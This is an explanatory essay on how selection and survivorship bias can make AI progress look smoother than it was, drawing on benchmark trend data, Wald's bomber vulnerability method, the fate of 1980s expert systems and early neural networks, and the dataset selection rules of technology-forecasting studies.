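# Selection and survivorship bias in the record of smooth machine learning progress

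## What it means to say that AI progress has been smooth

In discussions of artificial intelligence, smooth progress means that the best systems improve at a roughly constant rate over many years, even as the methods behind them change. Several well-known charts show this pattern, and people use them to forecast, reasoning that a trend that held through the last few major changes in method will probably hold through the next one. But the charts mostly omit approaches that stalled, tests that researchers dropped and measures that never showed a steady trend, so they may make progress look smoother than it was.

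Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) give a good example of such a chart in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They took 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule) and placed them on one scale, on which the best models gained about 0.55 units a year. They extended the line for three years and got a score of about 4.4 for October 2028, compared with 2.65 for GPT-5, the leading model at the time. They called this forecast naive and noted that it does not account for what drives the trend.

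What drives it has changed several times. From the 1950s to the 1980s most improvement came from rules that programmers wrote by hand. Statistical learning, where a program estimates its own parameters from data, took over in the 1990s. Labelled data with deep networks was the main driver from about 2012, and large-scale pretraining, meaning the training of one big model on a huge body of text, from about 2018. Since September 2024, when OpenAI released its first o1 models, reinforcement learning on reasoning has joined it: the developer rewards a model for working through a problem at length and getting the answer right. These models also compute for longer while answering, which the research group Epoch AI, in its *2024 Impact Report*, counted as a crucial driver. (The dates are rough and the periods overlap.)

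The next switch may already have begun. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, estimated that benchmark scores at the AI company Anthropic have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026). METR thought AI itself probably drove much of the gain, but had no decisive evidence.

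METR's best-known series starts in 2019 and Epoch AI's current one in 2023, both after pretraining had begun, so each contains only one completed switch, the arrival of reasoning models. To support a claim that progress held steady through several of these switches, somebody has to piece together a longer series from older benchmarks.

The frontier is the best result achieved so far on a measure, so a frontier line can never fall. A benchmark is saturated when its top scores are so near the ceiling that it no longer separates the best systems. Most benchmarks saturate within years, and some within months. Understanding AI, a newsletter, points out that there is no obvious way to compare scores across benchmarks, so each saturation leaves a gap in the record that someone must bridge. A reference class is the set of past cases from which a forecaster takes a base rate, such as earlier driver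 switches or earlier technologies.

### Four things "smooth" can mean

A person who calls a series smooth may mean that it has no jumps, that its slope never changed, that its points lie close to a line, or that someone could have predicted it in advance. People conflate these claims, which matters because a forecaster needs the series to be predictable, while people looking at it mostly notice how close its points are to a line.

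A jump is a rise above the earlier trend, and its natural unit is time:

jump in years = (actual value − extrapolated value) ÷ earlier yearly gain

If a score has been rising by 2 points a year and a new system lands 10 points above the extended trend line, the jump equals 5 years of progress at the earlier rate. The jump is measured from the extended line, not the last recorded value, which matters when the record has gaps. In an example from AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, a measure stands at 600, has been gaining 2 units a year, and reaches 800 five years later. The line would have reached 610 by then, so the jump is 190 units, or 95 years. Real jumps in AI tend to be smaller. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (AGI is AI with a person's general abilities) reports one in computer chess in 2007, worth a bit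 over five years.

The formula is less objective than it looks, because someone has to choose the earlier trend. One example is the arrival of reasoning models on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a regularly updated version of the scale that Ho and colleagues built. OpenAI's o1-mini scored 136.6 in September 2024. Epoch AI's fitted line for models without reasoning was at about 132.6 on that date and rising 6.4 points a year, so the jump comes to 0.6 years. But that line was fitted partly to models released as late as February 2025. A line drawn between the two ends of the frontier as it stood that summer, from GPT-4 (126.2 in March 2023) to Claude 3.5 Sonnet (130.0 in June 2024), rises only 3 points a year. That lowers the extrapolated value to 130.7 and increases the jump to about two years. The score is also uncertain, with a 90% interval from 133.0 to 138.0, and at the low end there is almost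 no jump from the fitted line.

Someone looking only for large jumps would miss all this. Since o1-mini, the same frontier has advanced faster, by about 14 points a year. By June 2026, when Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5, the old line would have reached only about 144. The initial jump accounts for 4 of the nearly 19 points between them, and the steeper slope accounts for the rest.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested for a break in the trend by fitting eight kinds of curve to four measures and comparing how well each curve predicted later data. On three of the measures, two separate straight lines did best overall, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, with the reasoning line two to three times as steep. A single straight line did best on the fourth measure, WeirdML V2, which gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools.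 But that series has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a break in it would be hard to detect. The date of the break is less certain than its existence. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, an earlier analysis of the same index, put it in April 2024, five months before the first reasoning model came out.

Judged by scatter instead, the recent period is the smoother one, even though it opened with a break. In September 2024, the band in which Epoch AI would expect the next frontier model to fall (with 90% probability) extended about 5 points either side of the non-reasoning line, or some ten months of progress at the rate of the time. The band around the reasoning line extends under 4 points either side, or three months of progress. o1-mini itself fell inside the old band, so a check on scatter alone would have treated it as an ordinary point.

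A series can look smooth by the usual visual standard and still give poor forecasts only a year ahead. METR's main measure is the time horizon, which is the length of task, in a skilled person's working time, that a model completes half the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) put its doubling time at about seven months since 2019, with a hint of acceleration from 2024, and METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) still described the series as a "smooth trend". Extending it implied a horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a METR staff member who had made forecasts against that background says that those for software engineering already felt much too conservative a month later. By November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) put the doubling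 time at about 3.6 months and reported public models reaching up to 27 hours on a new and harder set of tasks. That doubling time implies a tenfold rise per year, compared with a factor of 3.3 at the older rate.

Whether progress looks smooth also depends on the time scale. The frontier of Epoch AI's index gained only 0.3 points between March 2023 and February 2024, then rose 6 points between September and December 2024. Both episodes would be invisible on a chart covering several decades. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress*, an essay on the LessWrong forum, gives the example of world output, which fits a single accelerating curve over the last 10,000 years, even though the industrial revolution seems to come from nowhere on a scale of millennia. For a forecaster, the relevant scale is the length of the forecast, so a trend that is smooth over decades is not much help in planning for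 the next eighteen months.

### Wald's missing aircraft

Selection bias is error caused by including cases for reasons connected with the result. Survivorship bias is a type of selection bias in which cases that failed or stopped are missing from the record.

The usual illustration of survivorship bias is the story of Abraham Wald, a mathematician in the Statistical Research Group at Columbia University during the Second World War. In the popular story, the military wants to armour bombers where the returning planes show the most holes, and Wald tells them to armour the engines instead, because planes hit there did not come back. Casselman, in *The Legend of Abraham Wald*, found very little evidence for the dramatic parts. Wald's memoranda are highly technical and contain no advice for the military. The basic story does have support, however. W. Allen Wallis, a colleague in the group, later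 wrote that the military was inclined to protect the parts with the most hits on returning planes, and that Wald devised methods for estimating how vulnerable each part was.

Those methods are more instructive than the legend. Wald wrote the memoranda in about 1943, and the Center for Naval Analyses reprinted them decades later. In a hypothetical example, Wald (1980), in *A Method of Estimating Plane Vulnerability Based on Damage of Survivors*, sends out 400 planes, of which 359 return: 240 without a hit, 68 with one, 29 with two, 12 with three and 10 with four. He assumes that enemy fire accounts for every loss and that a plane survives any single hit with the same probability q. Planes that return with two hits are then a fraction q² of those that would have returned with two if no hit could down a plane. Dividing each count by the matching power of q undoes the losses, and the results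 must add up to the 160 planes that took at least one hit:

68/q + 29/q² + 12/q³ + 10/q⁴ = 160

The solution gives a plane about a 0.85 chance of surviving a hit. The engines make up 27% of the exposed area but show only 19% of the hits on returning planes. If shots land in proportion to area, the missing hits were on planes that went down, and the chance of surviving an engine hit is 0.85 × 0.193/0.269, or 0.61. An engine hit downs the plane 39% of the time. A hit to the fuselage, where returning planes show the most damage, downs it 5% of the time.

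Wald could estimate where the missing planes had been hit because he knew how many had taken off and could assume where bullets land. Nobody has a list of every method that AI researchers tried or every benchmark they published, so any correction to the record of AI progress will be rougher than his.

### How an uneven history could come to look even

Critics suspect that charts of AI progress look smooth because people forget stalled paradigms, replace awkward benchmarks and choose metrics after the fact. All of this certainly happens, but whether it makes a trend line straighter depends on further conditions that critics often don't state.

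A paradigm is a general approach to building AI systems, with its own methods and research community. Forgetting a paradigm changes a frontier line only if that paradigm once held the frontier, either on the charted measure or on the one people at the time would have charted. Its stall must also have kept the frontier flat for a while, and the chart must start after the flat stretch or skip it. Forgetting a paradigm that never led leaves the line unchanged but biases the reference class. A forecaster who counts only the approaches that succeeded will overestimate the chance that today's approach keeps progressing, or that a successor arrives on time.

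Replacing a saturated benchmark does not in itself bias the record. Keeping it on the chart would be worse, because scores would plateau while systems were still improving. Selection would hide stagnation only if scores on some benchmarks stalled well below the ceiling and researchers dropped those benchmarks more readily than ones with rising scores. The record can also miss a jump in performance that happens just as one benchmark replaces another. If few models were tested on both, whoever puts the two on one scale may mistake the jump for a difference in difficulty.

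The choice of metric matters only if there are several candidates, they show different shapes of progress, and the person choosing has some idea of those shapes beforehand. Such differences are easy to find, since three of Epoch AI's four measures bend and one does not. The choice of scale also affects the shape. A time horizon that doubles every seven months is a straight line on a logarithmic scale but an ever steeper curve on an ordinary one. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* recounts an argument in which Eliezer Yudkowsky pressed a version of this point on Paul Christiano, that progress may look gradual only in retrospect, once one knows what to plot.

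Selection can also make progress look less smooth than it was. Anyone who collects trends because they look abrupt, as AI Impacts did for its *Discontinuous progress investigation*, will overrepresent jumps.

### The case that the steadiness is real

The record may look smooth because progress was smooth. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress* contains the standard argument. Nearly all technologies combine many small innovations and can usually work fairly well without some of them, so whatever a team can do well in a year, it could probably have done slightly less well in 0.9 years. Individual components may suddenly start working while overall performance improves steadily, especially when many groups try different approaches. Firearms improved this way, from the arquebus through the musket to the rifle. The essay allows for two kinds of exception. Powered flight came suddenly largely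 because so few people were working on it, and the atomic bomb came suddenly because a chain reaction cannot start until every piece is in place.

Averaging over many advances can make progress look smooth. If a year's progress is the sum of independent advances of similar size that arrive at random, n of them in a typical year, the total varies from year to year by about 1/√n of its average. That is 50% with 4 advances a year, which would be easy to see on a chart, but only 10% with 100, which would look like nearly steady progress.

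This explanation depends on conditions that a change in what drives progress could violate. Epoch AI notes that longer computation at answering time, heavier reinforcement learning and written-out reasoning all arrived within the same few months of 2024. DeepSeek, Google and Anthropic had each released a reasoning model by the end of February 2025. Averaging over many groups does little to smooth out a change that they all adopt at once. It also doesn't guarantee a constant slope, since more researchers, or more productive ones, would steepen the trend without any single advance standing out. Epoch AI's index shows roughly a small jump followed by a large change in slope, which is compatible with many people working on many problems.

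The recent data cannot show whether progress has really been steady or only looks steady because of survivorship. Adding the stalled approaches and abandoned benchmarks back to the record should leave the trend line about as straight if the steadiness is real, but reveal flat stretches and steps if survivorship produced it.

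## Putting expert systems and early neural networks back into the record

Wald knew how many planes had taken off. The closest equivalent in AI is a funding plan, textbook or conference programme written before anyone could know which approaches would succeed. To recover lost paradigms, a forecaster can use one of these documents to list the approaches that seemed promising at the time, then trace what happened to each.

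It is best to finish the list before looking up any outcomes, because it is easy to drop entries that now look silly and add ones that later became famous. The follow-up dates should also be fixed in advance (at five, ten and twenty years, say), since an approach can look dead after ten years and thrive after thirty. Each entry has two outcomes: whether machines now do the task better, and whether the improvement came from the listed approach. Anyone asking how long the approach now driving progress will last needs the second outcome, but a chart of progress records only the first.

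### A plan from 1983

In *Strategic Computing* (1983), DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department, proposed a programme in "machine intelligence" with a budget of $50 million in the first year and $150 million in the third. The programme was to start with four areas that DARPA considered ready for development: expert systems, speech recognition, natural language and vision. DARPA thought recent progress was perhaps most stunning in expert systems, which are programs that imitate a specialist's decisions by applying hand-written rules.

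Hand-encoded knowledge was also central to DARPA's plans for the other three areas. Its researchers would build vision programs around models of the objects in a scene, and speech programs around explicit knowledge of how pronunciation varies. DARPA also planned to buy 25 to 40 Lisp machines a year. These were computers with processors designed for Lisp, the language most AI researchers then used.

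Most of the outcomes in the table come from two 2024 articles by Thomas Haigh, a historian of computing: *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, in *Communications of the ACM*, and its sequel, *Between the Booms*. The table illustrates the procedure and is far too small to give a base rate. The target dates are fiscal years.

| Entry in the 1983 plan | DARPA's target | The task since then | The method since then |
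|---|---|---|---|
| Expert systems | 30,000 rules, up from about 2,000 | Companies still automate decisions with rules | The market collapsed around 1990; the technique survives under other names |
| Speech recognition | 10,000 words from any speaker by 1992 | Usable dictation on home computers by the end of the 1990s | Statistical models took over from hand-encoded knowledge |
| Natural language | Understanding streams of text by 1993 | Continued to improve | Statistical parsing displaced hand-written rules by about 1992 |
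| Vision for a self-driving vehicle | Reconnaissance in a changing environment by 1992 | DARPA dropped the vehicle in 1987; related work continued at Carnegie Mellon University | Trained neural networks beat long-refined specialised methods in 2012 |
| Lisp machines | A model ten times faster from 1987 | General-purpose computers now run the same software | DARPA turned to numerical computing |

Within about ten years, hand-encoded knowledge was no longer the leading approach in speech and language, and most of the commercial interest in expert systems had gone. Results on these tasks kept improving with other methods, so a chart of speech recognition performance could rise through the whole period without showing that the approach DARPA favoured in 1983 had been overtaken.

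These five failures are closer to one case than to five in an estimate of how often a leading approach loses its lead. The first four entries all depended on the idea that programmers could make a machine competent by writing down what people know, and the Lisp machines existed mainly to run the resulting programs.

The list also has a serious omission in neural networks, which are programs that learn by adjusting the strengths of connections between many simple units. The text of the plan never mentions them, and it includes machine learning only as a capability for later development. In her textbook of the same year, one of the two leading ones, Elaine Rich dismissed learning from random networks in two sentences. The statistical approach to speech recognition was further along than either document suggests. According to Haigh, a group at IBM had a system by 1984 that could reliably transcribe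 words from a 5,000-word vocabulary, although a mainframe needed a whole night for each sentence.

An old document protects against hindsight but has its own selection bias, towards whatever its authors and their colleagues respected. The remedy is to add a second list from a different research community. The programme of a pattern recognition conference would be a good choice here, because many people working on learning systems were in engineering departments and did not think of themselves as AI researchers.

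### How expert systems worked

An expert system consists of a set of rules and an inference engine, a general program that applies them. Each rule has the form "if these conditions hold, do this". In the simplest arrangement, the engine keeps a list of known facts and looks for a rule whose conditions match them. It applies that rule, which adds or changes a fact, and repeats the process until no rule matches.

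Suppose a customer orders a computer with three disk drives, and the cabinet has room for two. One rule adds a second cabinet when a drive doesn't fit. The new cabinet then triggers the rule that every cabinet needs a power supply. The engine keeps applying rules this way until the order is complete. Some engines instead work backward from a hypothesis to the facts that would support it, as Mycin, a Stanford program for diagnosing blood infections, did.

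Because the engine was separate from the rules, people could reuse it. Edward Feigenbaum's group at Stanford extracted the engine from Mycin and offered it as a shell, called Emycin, that others could fill with rules for a different subject. Specialists called knowledge engineers interviewed experts, wrote candidate rules and ran them on test cases. When the system got a case wrong, they traced the error back through the chain of rules and asked the expert what to change.

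The best-known commercial example was XCON, which John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon designed for the computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC). It turned a customer's requirements for one of DEC's VAX computers into a configuration that the factory could build. The first release had 480 rules. According to Haigh, almost every textbook or magazine discussion of expert systems mentioned that XCON had cut months from delivery times by removing a long stage of review and testing, and DEC boasted that XCON and a related system saved it more than $40 million a year. That figure comes from DEC, which treated XCON as a showpiece, but even a fraction of those savings would have been a real success.

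Japan's Fifth Generation project, a ten-year government programme begun in 1982, raised expectations further. It aimed to build parallel computers that were designed for logical inference and that people could talk to in ordinary language. Feigenbaum presented it to Americans as a major economic threat, warning that Japan would overtake the United States in computing as it had in televisions and motorcycles. DARPA's plan, the Alvey programme in Britain and ESPRIT in Europe all appeared in this climate. The Japanese project produced working prototypes, but few people outside it adopted them, partly because ordinary computers were improving quickly.

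### Why growth stopped

DARPA's plan describes a radar that failed when four enemy aircraft approached together and then split up. It jittered around the middle of the group until it had lost all four, and engineers took several days to reprogram it. DARPA had expected expert systems to make this kind of adaptation easier, since people could quickly edit the rules.

Upkeep was one of the main reasons companies gave up on expert systems. By 1989 DEC had 59 technical staff maintaining its internal systems. Even at $100,000 each, they would have cost about $6 million a year, less than DEC said the systems saved. But few companies had a problem as valuable as configuring VAX computers, and many that bought the software to replace scarce specialists had to hire others, also scarce, to maintain it.

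The burden can also grow faster than the number of rules. A new rule may interact with any existing rule, and n rules form n(n − 1)/2 pairs. XCON's original 480 rules form about 115,000 pairs, the 2,000 rules of a typical system in 1983 form 2 million, and DARPA's target of 30,000 rules would form 450 million. Most pairs never interact, and a good design keeps unrelated rules apart, but somebody still has to know which pairs do interact.

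A related problem was brittleness, the tendency of a system to work well on cases its rules cover and fail badly on others. *Advanced Information Systems*, an overview of the field, reports that Mycin performed well when its rules were complete and correct, but that doctors found it hard to trace the rules behind a mistake. Researchers then built a second expert system, TEIRESIAS, to help doctors trace those rules. In *Expert Systems*, Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986) thought that writing expert systems directly in Lisp, the simplest way to build them, suited small bodies of knowledge that seldom changed.

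The market for Lisp machines collapsed in the late 1980s, when cheaper general-purpose computers could do the same work. The collapse is better evidence about the hardware business than about rule-based systems. In a British survey, D'Agapeyeff and Hawkins found that special workstations had made little impression on business users, who mostly ran expert systems on personal computers. The systems in use were fairly simple. IEEE Spectrum's *The Turbulent Past and Uncertain Future of Artificial Intelligence* notes that the cheap computers that displaced expert systems later gave neural network researchers the computing power they needed.

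*Early Expert-Systems* (Gill, 1995) has the best evidence on what happened to individual systems, and its procedure was much the same as the one above. Gill took a subset of the systems in a 1987 catalogue of commercial expert systems and telephoned their owners to find out how they had fared by 1992. About a third were still thriving, and most of the others had fallen into disuse. The usual causes were managerial, such as users who never accepted the system, developers who left, or a badly handled change from development to maintenance. Failure to meet technical or economic goals did not explain the pattern.

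I would be wary of drawing the line between managerial and technical causes too sharply.

A system that only its original developers can maintain has a technical weakness, even if its owner blames staff turnover. The 1987 catalogue also left out projects that had already failed, so the survival rate for everything companies tried was probably below a third. Investors had been even more optimistic. Gill notes that a predicted $4 billion market turned out to be about a tenth of that size.

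### Why expert systems are missing from modern charts

A progress chart needs a score that many systems share, and expert systems never had one. DEC measured XCON in dollars and delivery times. DARPA planned to judge each kind of program against the needs of its own military application. For example, it planned to test an assistant for fighter pilots by comparing how well they fought with and without it. DARPA's plan does call for common benchmarks, but they are for comparing computer architectures. Expert systems also can't be placed on charts that plot models by training compute (the amount of calculation used to train them), because people wrote their rules and no training took place.

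People did count rules, and by that measure progress never stalled. XCON started with 480 rules, DARPA aimed for 30,000, and Cyc, a project Doug Lenat began in the 1980s to encode everyday knowledge, now has 30 million. On a logarithmic scale, that would look like steady progress. Lenat had hoped Cyc would eventually know enough to learn the rest by reading, but it never reached that point.

Putting expert systems back therefore changes the reference class for forecasts without adding a flat stretch to any existing chart. Nobody was keeping a general measure of AI capability around 1990, so nobody knows whether it would have levelled off. A forecaster who looks only at the drivers on modern charts will miss one that attracted governments, large companies and many start-ups, saved at least one firm a lot of money, and then stopped spreading within a decade.

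### Neural networks before 2006

Neural networks left more evidence than expert systems because researchers tested them on shared data. They are also older. In the late 1950s Frank Rosenblatt designed the Mark I Perceptron, a machine that learned to recognise images. It had a 400-pixel camera, 512 weights and eight outputs, and training adjusted the weights to better fit a set of examples.

In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published a book showing that a perceptron with a single layer of weights could recognise only a limited range of patterns. The standard small example is a unit that should respond when exactly one of its two inputs is on. It multiplies the inputs by weights w₁ and w₂ and responds if the total exceeds a threshold t. The task then imposes four conditions:

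- with both inputs off, 0 ≤ t
- with only the first on, w₁ > t
- with only the second on, w₂ > t
- with both on, w₁ + w₂ ≤ t

The middle two conditions give w₁ + w₂ > 2t. Since t is not negative, 2t is at least t, so w₁ + w₂ > t, which contradicts the last condition. So no choice of weights will work, however long the training lasts.

Extra layers between input and output remove this limit, but they make it hard to tell which of the many weights to change after a mistake. Backpropagation solves this by calculating, layer by layer from the output backwards, how much a small change in each weight would reduce the error. In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams presented the method in the journal *Nature*, and interest in neural networks revived. Bell Labs developed networks that read handwritten digits, and by 1996 commercial cheque-reading machines were using them.

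Neural networks then went out of fashion a second time. Simard, Steinkraus and Platt wrote in *Best Practices for Convolutional Neural Networks Applied to Visual Document Analysis* (2003) that researchers had lost interest in them over the previous five years. They recalled that the organisers of the 2000 Neural Information Processing Systems conference had said that having "neural networks" in a paper's title was negatively correlated with acceptance. The correlation was positive for support vector machines, a rival method that separates categories by the widest possible margin, and for Bayesian networks, which represent probabilities explicitly.

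This is good evidence of low standing, but it is second-hand and includes no numbers. Reviewers may have been prejudiced, or the stronger researchers may have moved to newer methods, so that the remaining papers were weaker. Simard and colleagues blamed the slowdown on a belief that training a network took "arcane black magic", and they tried to show otherwise in their paper.

### What the handwriting results show

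Their test was MNIST, a collection of 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images of handwritten digits. In 1998 LeCun, Bottou and colleagues, in *Gradient-Based Learning Applied to Document Recognition*, had compared many methods on it. Several of the best systems were convolutional networks, which look for the same small patterns across the whole image. Simard and colleagues set their own results beside the earlier ones:

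| System | Distortions used to create extra training images | Test error |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected network, 1998 | Simple | 1.6% |
| Convolutional network (LeNet-5), 1998 | Simple | 0.8% |
| Combination of convolutional networks, 1998 | Simple | 0.7% |
| Best earlier support vector machine | Simple | 0.6% |
| Fully connected network, 2003 | Elastic | 0.7% |
| Convolutional network, 2003 | Simple | 0.6% |
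| Convolutional network, 2003 | Elastic | 0.4% |

The simple distortions shifted, rotated or skewed an image. Simard and colleagues made the elastic distortions by moving each pixel a random amount and smoothing the movements so that neighbouring pixels moved together, which imitates an unsteady hand. This reduced the convolutional network's error from 0.6% to 0.4%. Their computers were also about 30 times as fast as those used in the earlier experiments, so they could train for much longer.

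The best network error fell from 0.7% to 0.4% during the years when networks lost their standing. On 10,000 test images, that is about 70 mistakes falling to 40. Chance alone would typically move counts of this size by six to eight, so the improvement is probably real, but the gap between 0.7% and 0.6% is too small to rank those two systems. The table covers only two dates, which is too few to establish a trend or show whether the gains were gradual.

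Performance on this task kept improving even while the reputation of neural networks stalled. It is much less clear whether this was also true of harder tasks. Digits are small, tidy images with only ten possible answers, and neural networks suited them from the start. The MNIST record is also familiar partly because neural networks later succeeded, so the evidence against a stall has some survivorship bias of its own. In speech recognition, networks seem to have caught up only in 2009, when Hinton and two students spent a summer at Microsoft and within months matched a system that had taken the company more than a decade to develop.

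For expert systems the pattern is nearly the reverse. Money and reputation clearly collapsed, but nobody measured general performance well enough to say what happened to it. These losses can reinforce each other. Senator, in *Implications for AI Research*, points out that a commercial bust also affects research funding and the topics that researchers choose. But a forecaster who reads that a paradigm "stalled" should check whether the source means money, reputation or performance, since only a stall in performance bears directly on a performance chart.

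### Comebacks and changes of name

A stalled method can recover, as neural networks did, so whether it counts as a failure depends on the follow-up date. In 2012 Hinton and his students Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever entered a network called AlexNet in the ImageNet image recognition competition, and it beat every other entry by a wide margin. By then, networks had been out of favour for about 14 years, after an earlier gap of 17 years between Minsky and Papert's book and the *Nature* article. A 1998 forecast that networks were finished for practical purposes would have been right over the next five years but badly wrong over the next twenty.

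The story of neural networks' comeback is itself subject to survivorship bias, since people retell their long years out of favor because they ended well. Artificial life, which included programs that copied themselves, mutated and competed for computer time, attracted a lot of interest in the early 1990s and then faded as a unified field. Few accounts of AI progress mention it. One famous comeback isn't enough to estimate what share of stalled paradigms return.

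Successes can also disappear from the record. In 1984 Drew McDermott, a Yale professor, warned a conference about a possible collapse in which "everybody hurriedly changes the names of their research projects to something else." Much of what he described happened. During the 1990s companies kept automating decisions with encoded rules but called it business logic, and rules also became central to network security. Software Memories' *AI memories*, a recollection by someone who worked with AI vendors in the 1980s, describes how the expert system company IntelliCorp moved into object-oriented programming.

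Some researchers whose methods won out did not call their work AI either. IBM did not regard its statistical speech research as AI, and for years neural network researchers preferred to call their work machine learning. A search for "expert systems" after 1990 will therefore overstate their decline, and a search for "artificial intelligence" will miss much of what replaced them. It is safer to track programs by what they do than by what people call them. Even then, it may be unclear whether the work succeeded. Issues in Science and Technology's *Computer technology*, a review of a history of DARPA's programme, says that calling the programme a failure is misleading and that few measures exist for judging it.

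### Were there really two AI winters?

Many histories describe two "AI winters", periods when funding and confidence fell, the first in the mid-1970s and the second from the late 1980s. In *There Was No 'First AI Winter'* (Communications of the ACM, 2023), Haigh argues that the first never happened, at least as a general decline. During what were supposedly the worst years, membership of SIGART, then the main American society for AI, rose from 1,241 in 1973 to 3,500 in mid-1978, or about 23% a year. Its parent organisation, the Association for Computing Machinery, grew by less than 50% between 1969 and 1978.

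Haigh suggests that any cuts hurt most at a few elite laboratories that depended on DARPA. People from those laboratories gave the keynote speeches and wrote the memoirs, so their bad years came to be seen as the whole field's. This selection bias makes the past look rougher than it was. Membership figures, however, are not evidence that the technology was advancing steadily, because they measure interest, and a field can attract new people without getting better results.

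Haigh does accept the second winter. Combined attendance at AI conferences peaked in 1986, reached its lowest point around 1999 and fully recovered only in the early 2010s. Yet during this slump, the longest in AI's reputation, the field was moving from hand-written rules to methods that learn from data. Judea Pearl published his book on probabilistic reasoning in 1988, statistical parsing became standard by about 1992, and both cheque-reading neural networks and usable dictation software reached the market before the end of the 1990s.

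## Checking how the cases in a dataset were chosen

Expert systems are missing from modern charts because nobody gave them a shared score. Other cases are missing because the dataset's selection rule excluded them. Researchers usually publish this rule, often in an appendix, and it is worth reading before looking at the trend line. It matters most whether a case had to do well to be included. If so, the dataset can show how fast successful cases improved, but not how often cases succeed. It also helps to know whether the researchers removed anything after seeing the data.

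### Technologies that had to improve

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, tested whether extending past trends would have predicted the cost of products ranging from transistors to beer. They started with 66 technologies, chosen mainly because cost data were available. They then dropped 13 whose costs showed no statistically significant fall, explaining that they were interested in technologies that are improving. These rows from their table show how the rule worked:

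| Technology | Years of data | Average yearly change in log cost | Typical variation in that change | p-value | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors | 38 | −0.50 | 0.24 | 0.00 | Kept |
| Solar modules | 34 | −0.10 | 0.15 | 0.00 | Kept |
| Neoprene rubber | 13 | −0.02 | 0.02 | 0.00 | Kept |
| Corn (US) | 34 | −0.02 | 0.17 | 0.30 | Dropped |
| Crude oil | 23 | +0.01 | 0.07 | 0.66 | Dropped |
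| Nuclear electricity | 20 | +0.13 | 0.22 | 0.99 | Dropped |

A yearly change of −0.02 in log cost is a fall of about 2%, and nuclear electricity's +0.13 is a rise of about 14%. The p-value is the probability of seeing a fall at least as clear as the one observed if the cost had no real trend. Farmer and Lafond kept technologies with a p-value below 10%.

The rule selects for steadiness as well as improvement. The test divides the average yearly fall by the uncertainty in that average:

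t = average yearly fall ÷ (typical variation ÷ √number of yearly changes)

The rule was meant to keep technologies that were improving, and a technology needs a t-statistic of about 1.3 to pass. Neoprene and corn both became cheaper by about 2% a year. Neoprene's cost fell so evenly that 12 yearly changes give a t-statistic of about 3.5, while corn's varied so much that 33 changes give only about 0.7. The rule therefore also removed some of the most erratic technologies.

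Most of the 53 technologies that remained clearly did improve. Fifty of them would pass even at the stricter 5% level, where only about three of the 66 would pass by chance. But 39 of the 53 are chemicals and only four are computer hardware. A technology also had to sell for years before anyone could compile a price series, so the dataset could not include products that never reached the market.

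Farmer and Lafond then used hindcasting, which means making a forecast from a past date using only earlier data and comparing it with what happened. For each technology and each possible starting year, they took the average yearly change over the previous five years and extended it up to 20 years ahead:

forecast log cost in τ years = current log cost + τ × average yearly change over the last m years

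This produced 6,391 forecasts. If each year's cost change includes a random shock whose effect lasts, and the shocks are independent, the expected squared error is proportional to

τ + τ²/m

The first term comes from new shocks that accumulate after the forecast. The second comes from error in the estimated slope, whose effect grows the further ahead the forecast extends. With m = 5, compared with errors one year ahead, typical errors should be about three times as large after five years and nine times as large after 20. Actual errors grew at roughly this pace. Squared errors were about twice as large as the simple model implies, which Farmer and Lafond explained by letting part of each year's shock carry over into the next.

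They applied the significance test to each technology's whole record, including the years they treated as unknown when making forecasts. Someone forecasting early in the nuclear series could not have known to leave it out. A technology whose costs fell for ten years and then rose for ten would probably fail the test too. Removing it would also remove the forecasts made while its costs were falling, which would have been among the least accurate in the study. Even without such cases, forecasts more than 11 years ahead tended to be too optimistic.

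Farmer and Lafond checked whether their results depended on the choice of technologies. In each of 10,000 trials, they randomly removed about half of the 53, and errors grew in much the same way. They also varied the length of the fitting period and the maximum forecast horizon. These checks show that no small group of technologies was responsible for the result, but none of them included the 13 excluded technologies. Since the data exist, the obvious next step would be to run the same forecasts on all 66.

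The 53 technologies are good evidence of how wide the error bars should be for a technology whose costs keep falling, but not of how often an improving technology stops improving. The same caution applies to Farmer and Lafond's 5% probability that solar modules would cost more in 2030 than in 2013, because they tested the method only on technologies that passed the screen.

### How often technologies jump

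AI Impacts selected in the opposite direction, looking for examples of abrupt progress where its researchers expected to find them. They collected about ninety suggestions by asking on Facebook and Quora, offering a bounty and searching for images of abrupt graphs. When AI Impacts described the method, around fifty suggestions were still unexamined or unfinished. The researchers often gave up on a measure if they couldn't find clear data.

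| Stage | Number remaining |
|---|---|
| Suggestions of possible jumps | About 90 |
| Areas with a completed case study | 21 |
| Trends measured in those areas | 38 |
| Trends with a jump of at least 10 years | 20 |
| Trends with a jump of at least 100 years | 15 |
| Trends with a jump of at least 100 years that clearly broke from an established trend | 12 |

AI Impacts calls the jumps in the last row large and robust, and a researcher judged whether the earlier trend was clear enough for a jump to qualify. The 12 trends contain 14 such jumps but only ten events, because one event can affect several measures. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) gives the total number of trends as both 37 and 38. If the total is 38, 32% of the trends had a large, robust jump.

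AI Impacts describes its results as a loose upper bound on how common such jumps are in similar trends. The bound is loose partly because the researchers covered some trends only briefly and may have missed jumps. The average also depends heavily on what the trends measure. Sixteen trends tracked features of products, such as the size of ships or the height of buildings, and averaged 4.6 jumps of at least ten years. The other 22 trends averaged 0.7. Six of those 22 tracked how well a product did its main job, which is closer to what an AI benchmark measures, and had only two jumps between them, neither large.

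The definition of a jump also excludes sudden progress that only makes up for a stall. If a measure stays flat for a century and then returns to its old trend line all at once, the return doesn't count as a jump. A trend can therefore have no jumps by this definition and still include a very long stall.

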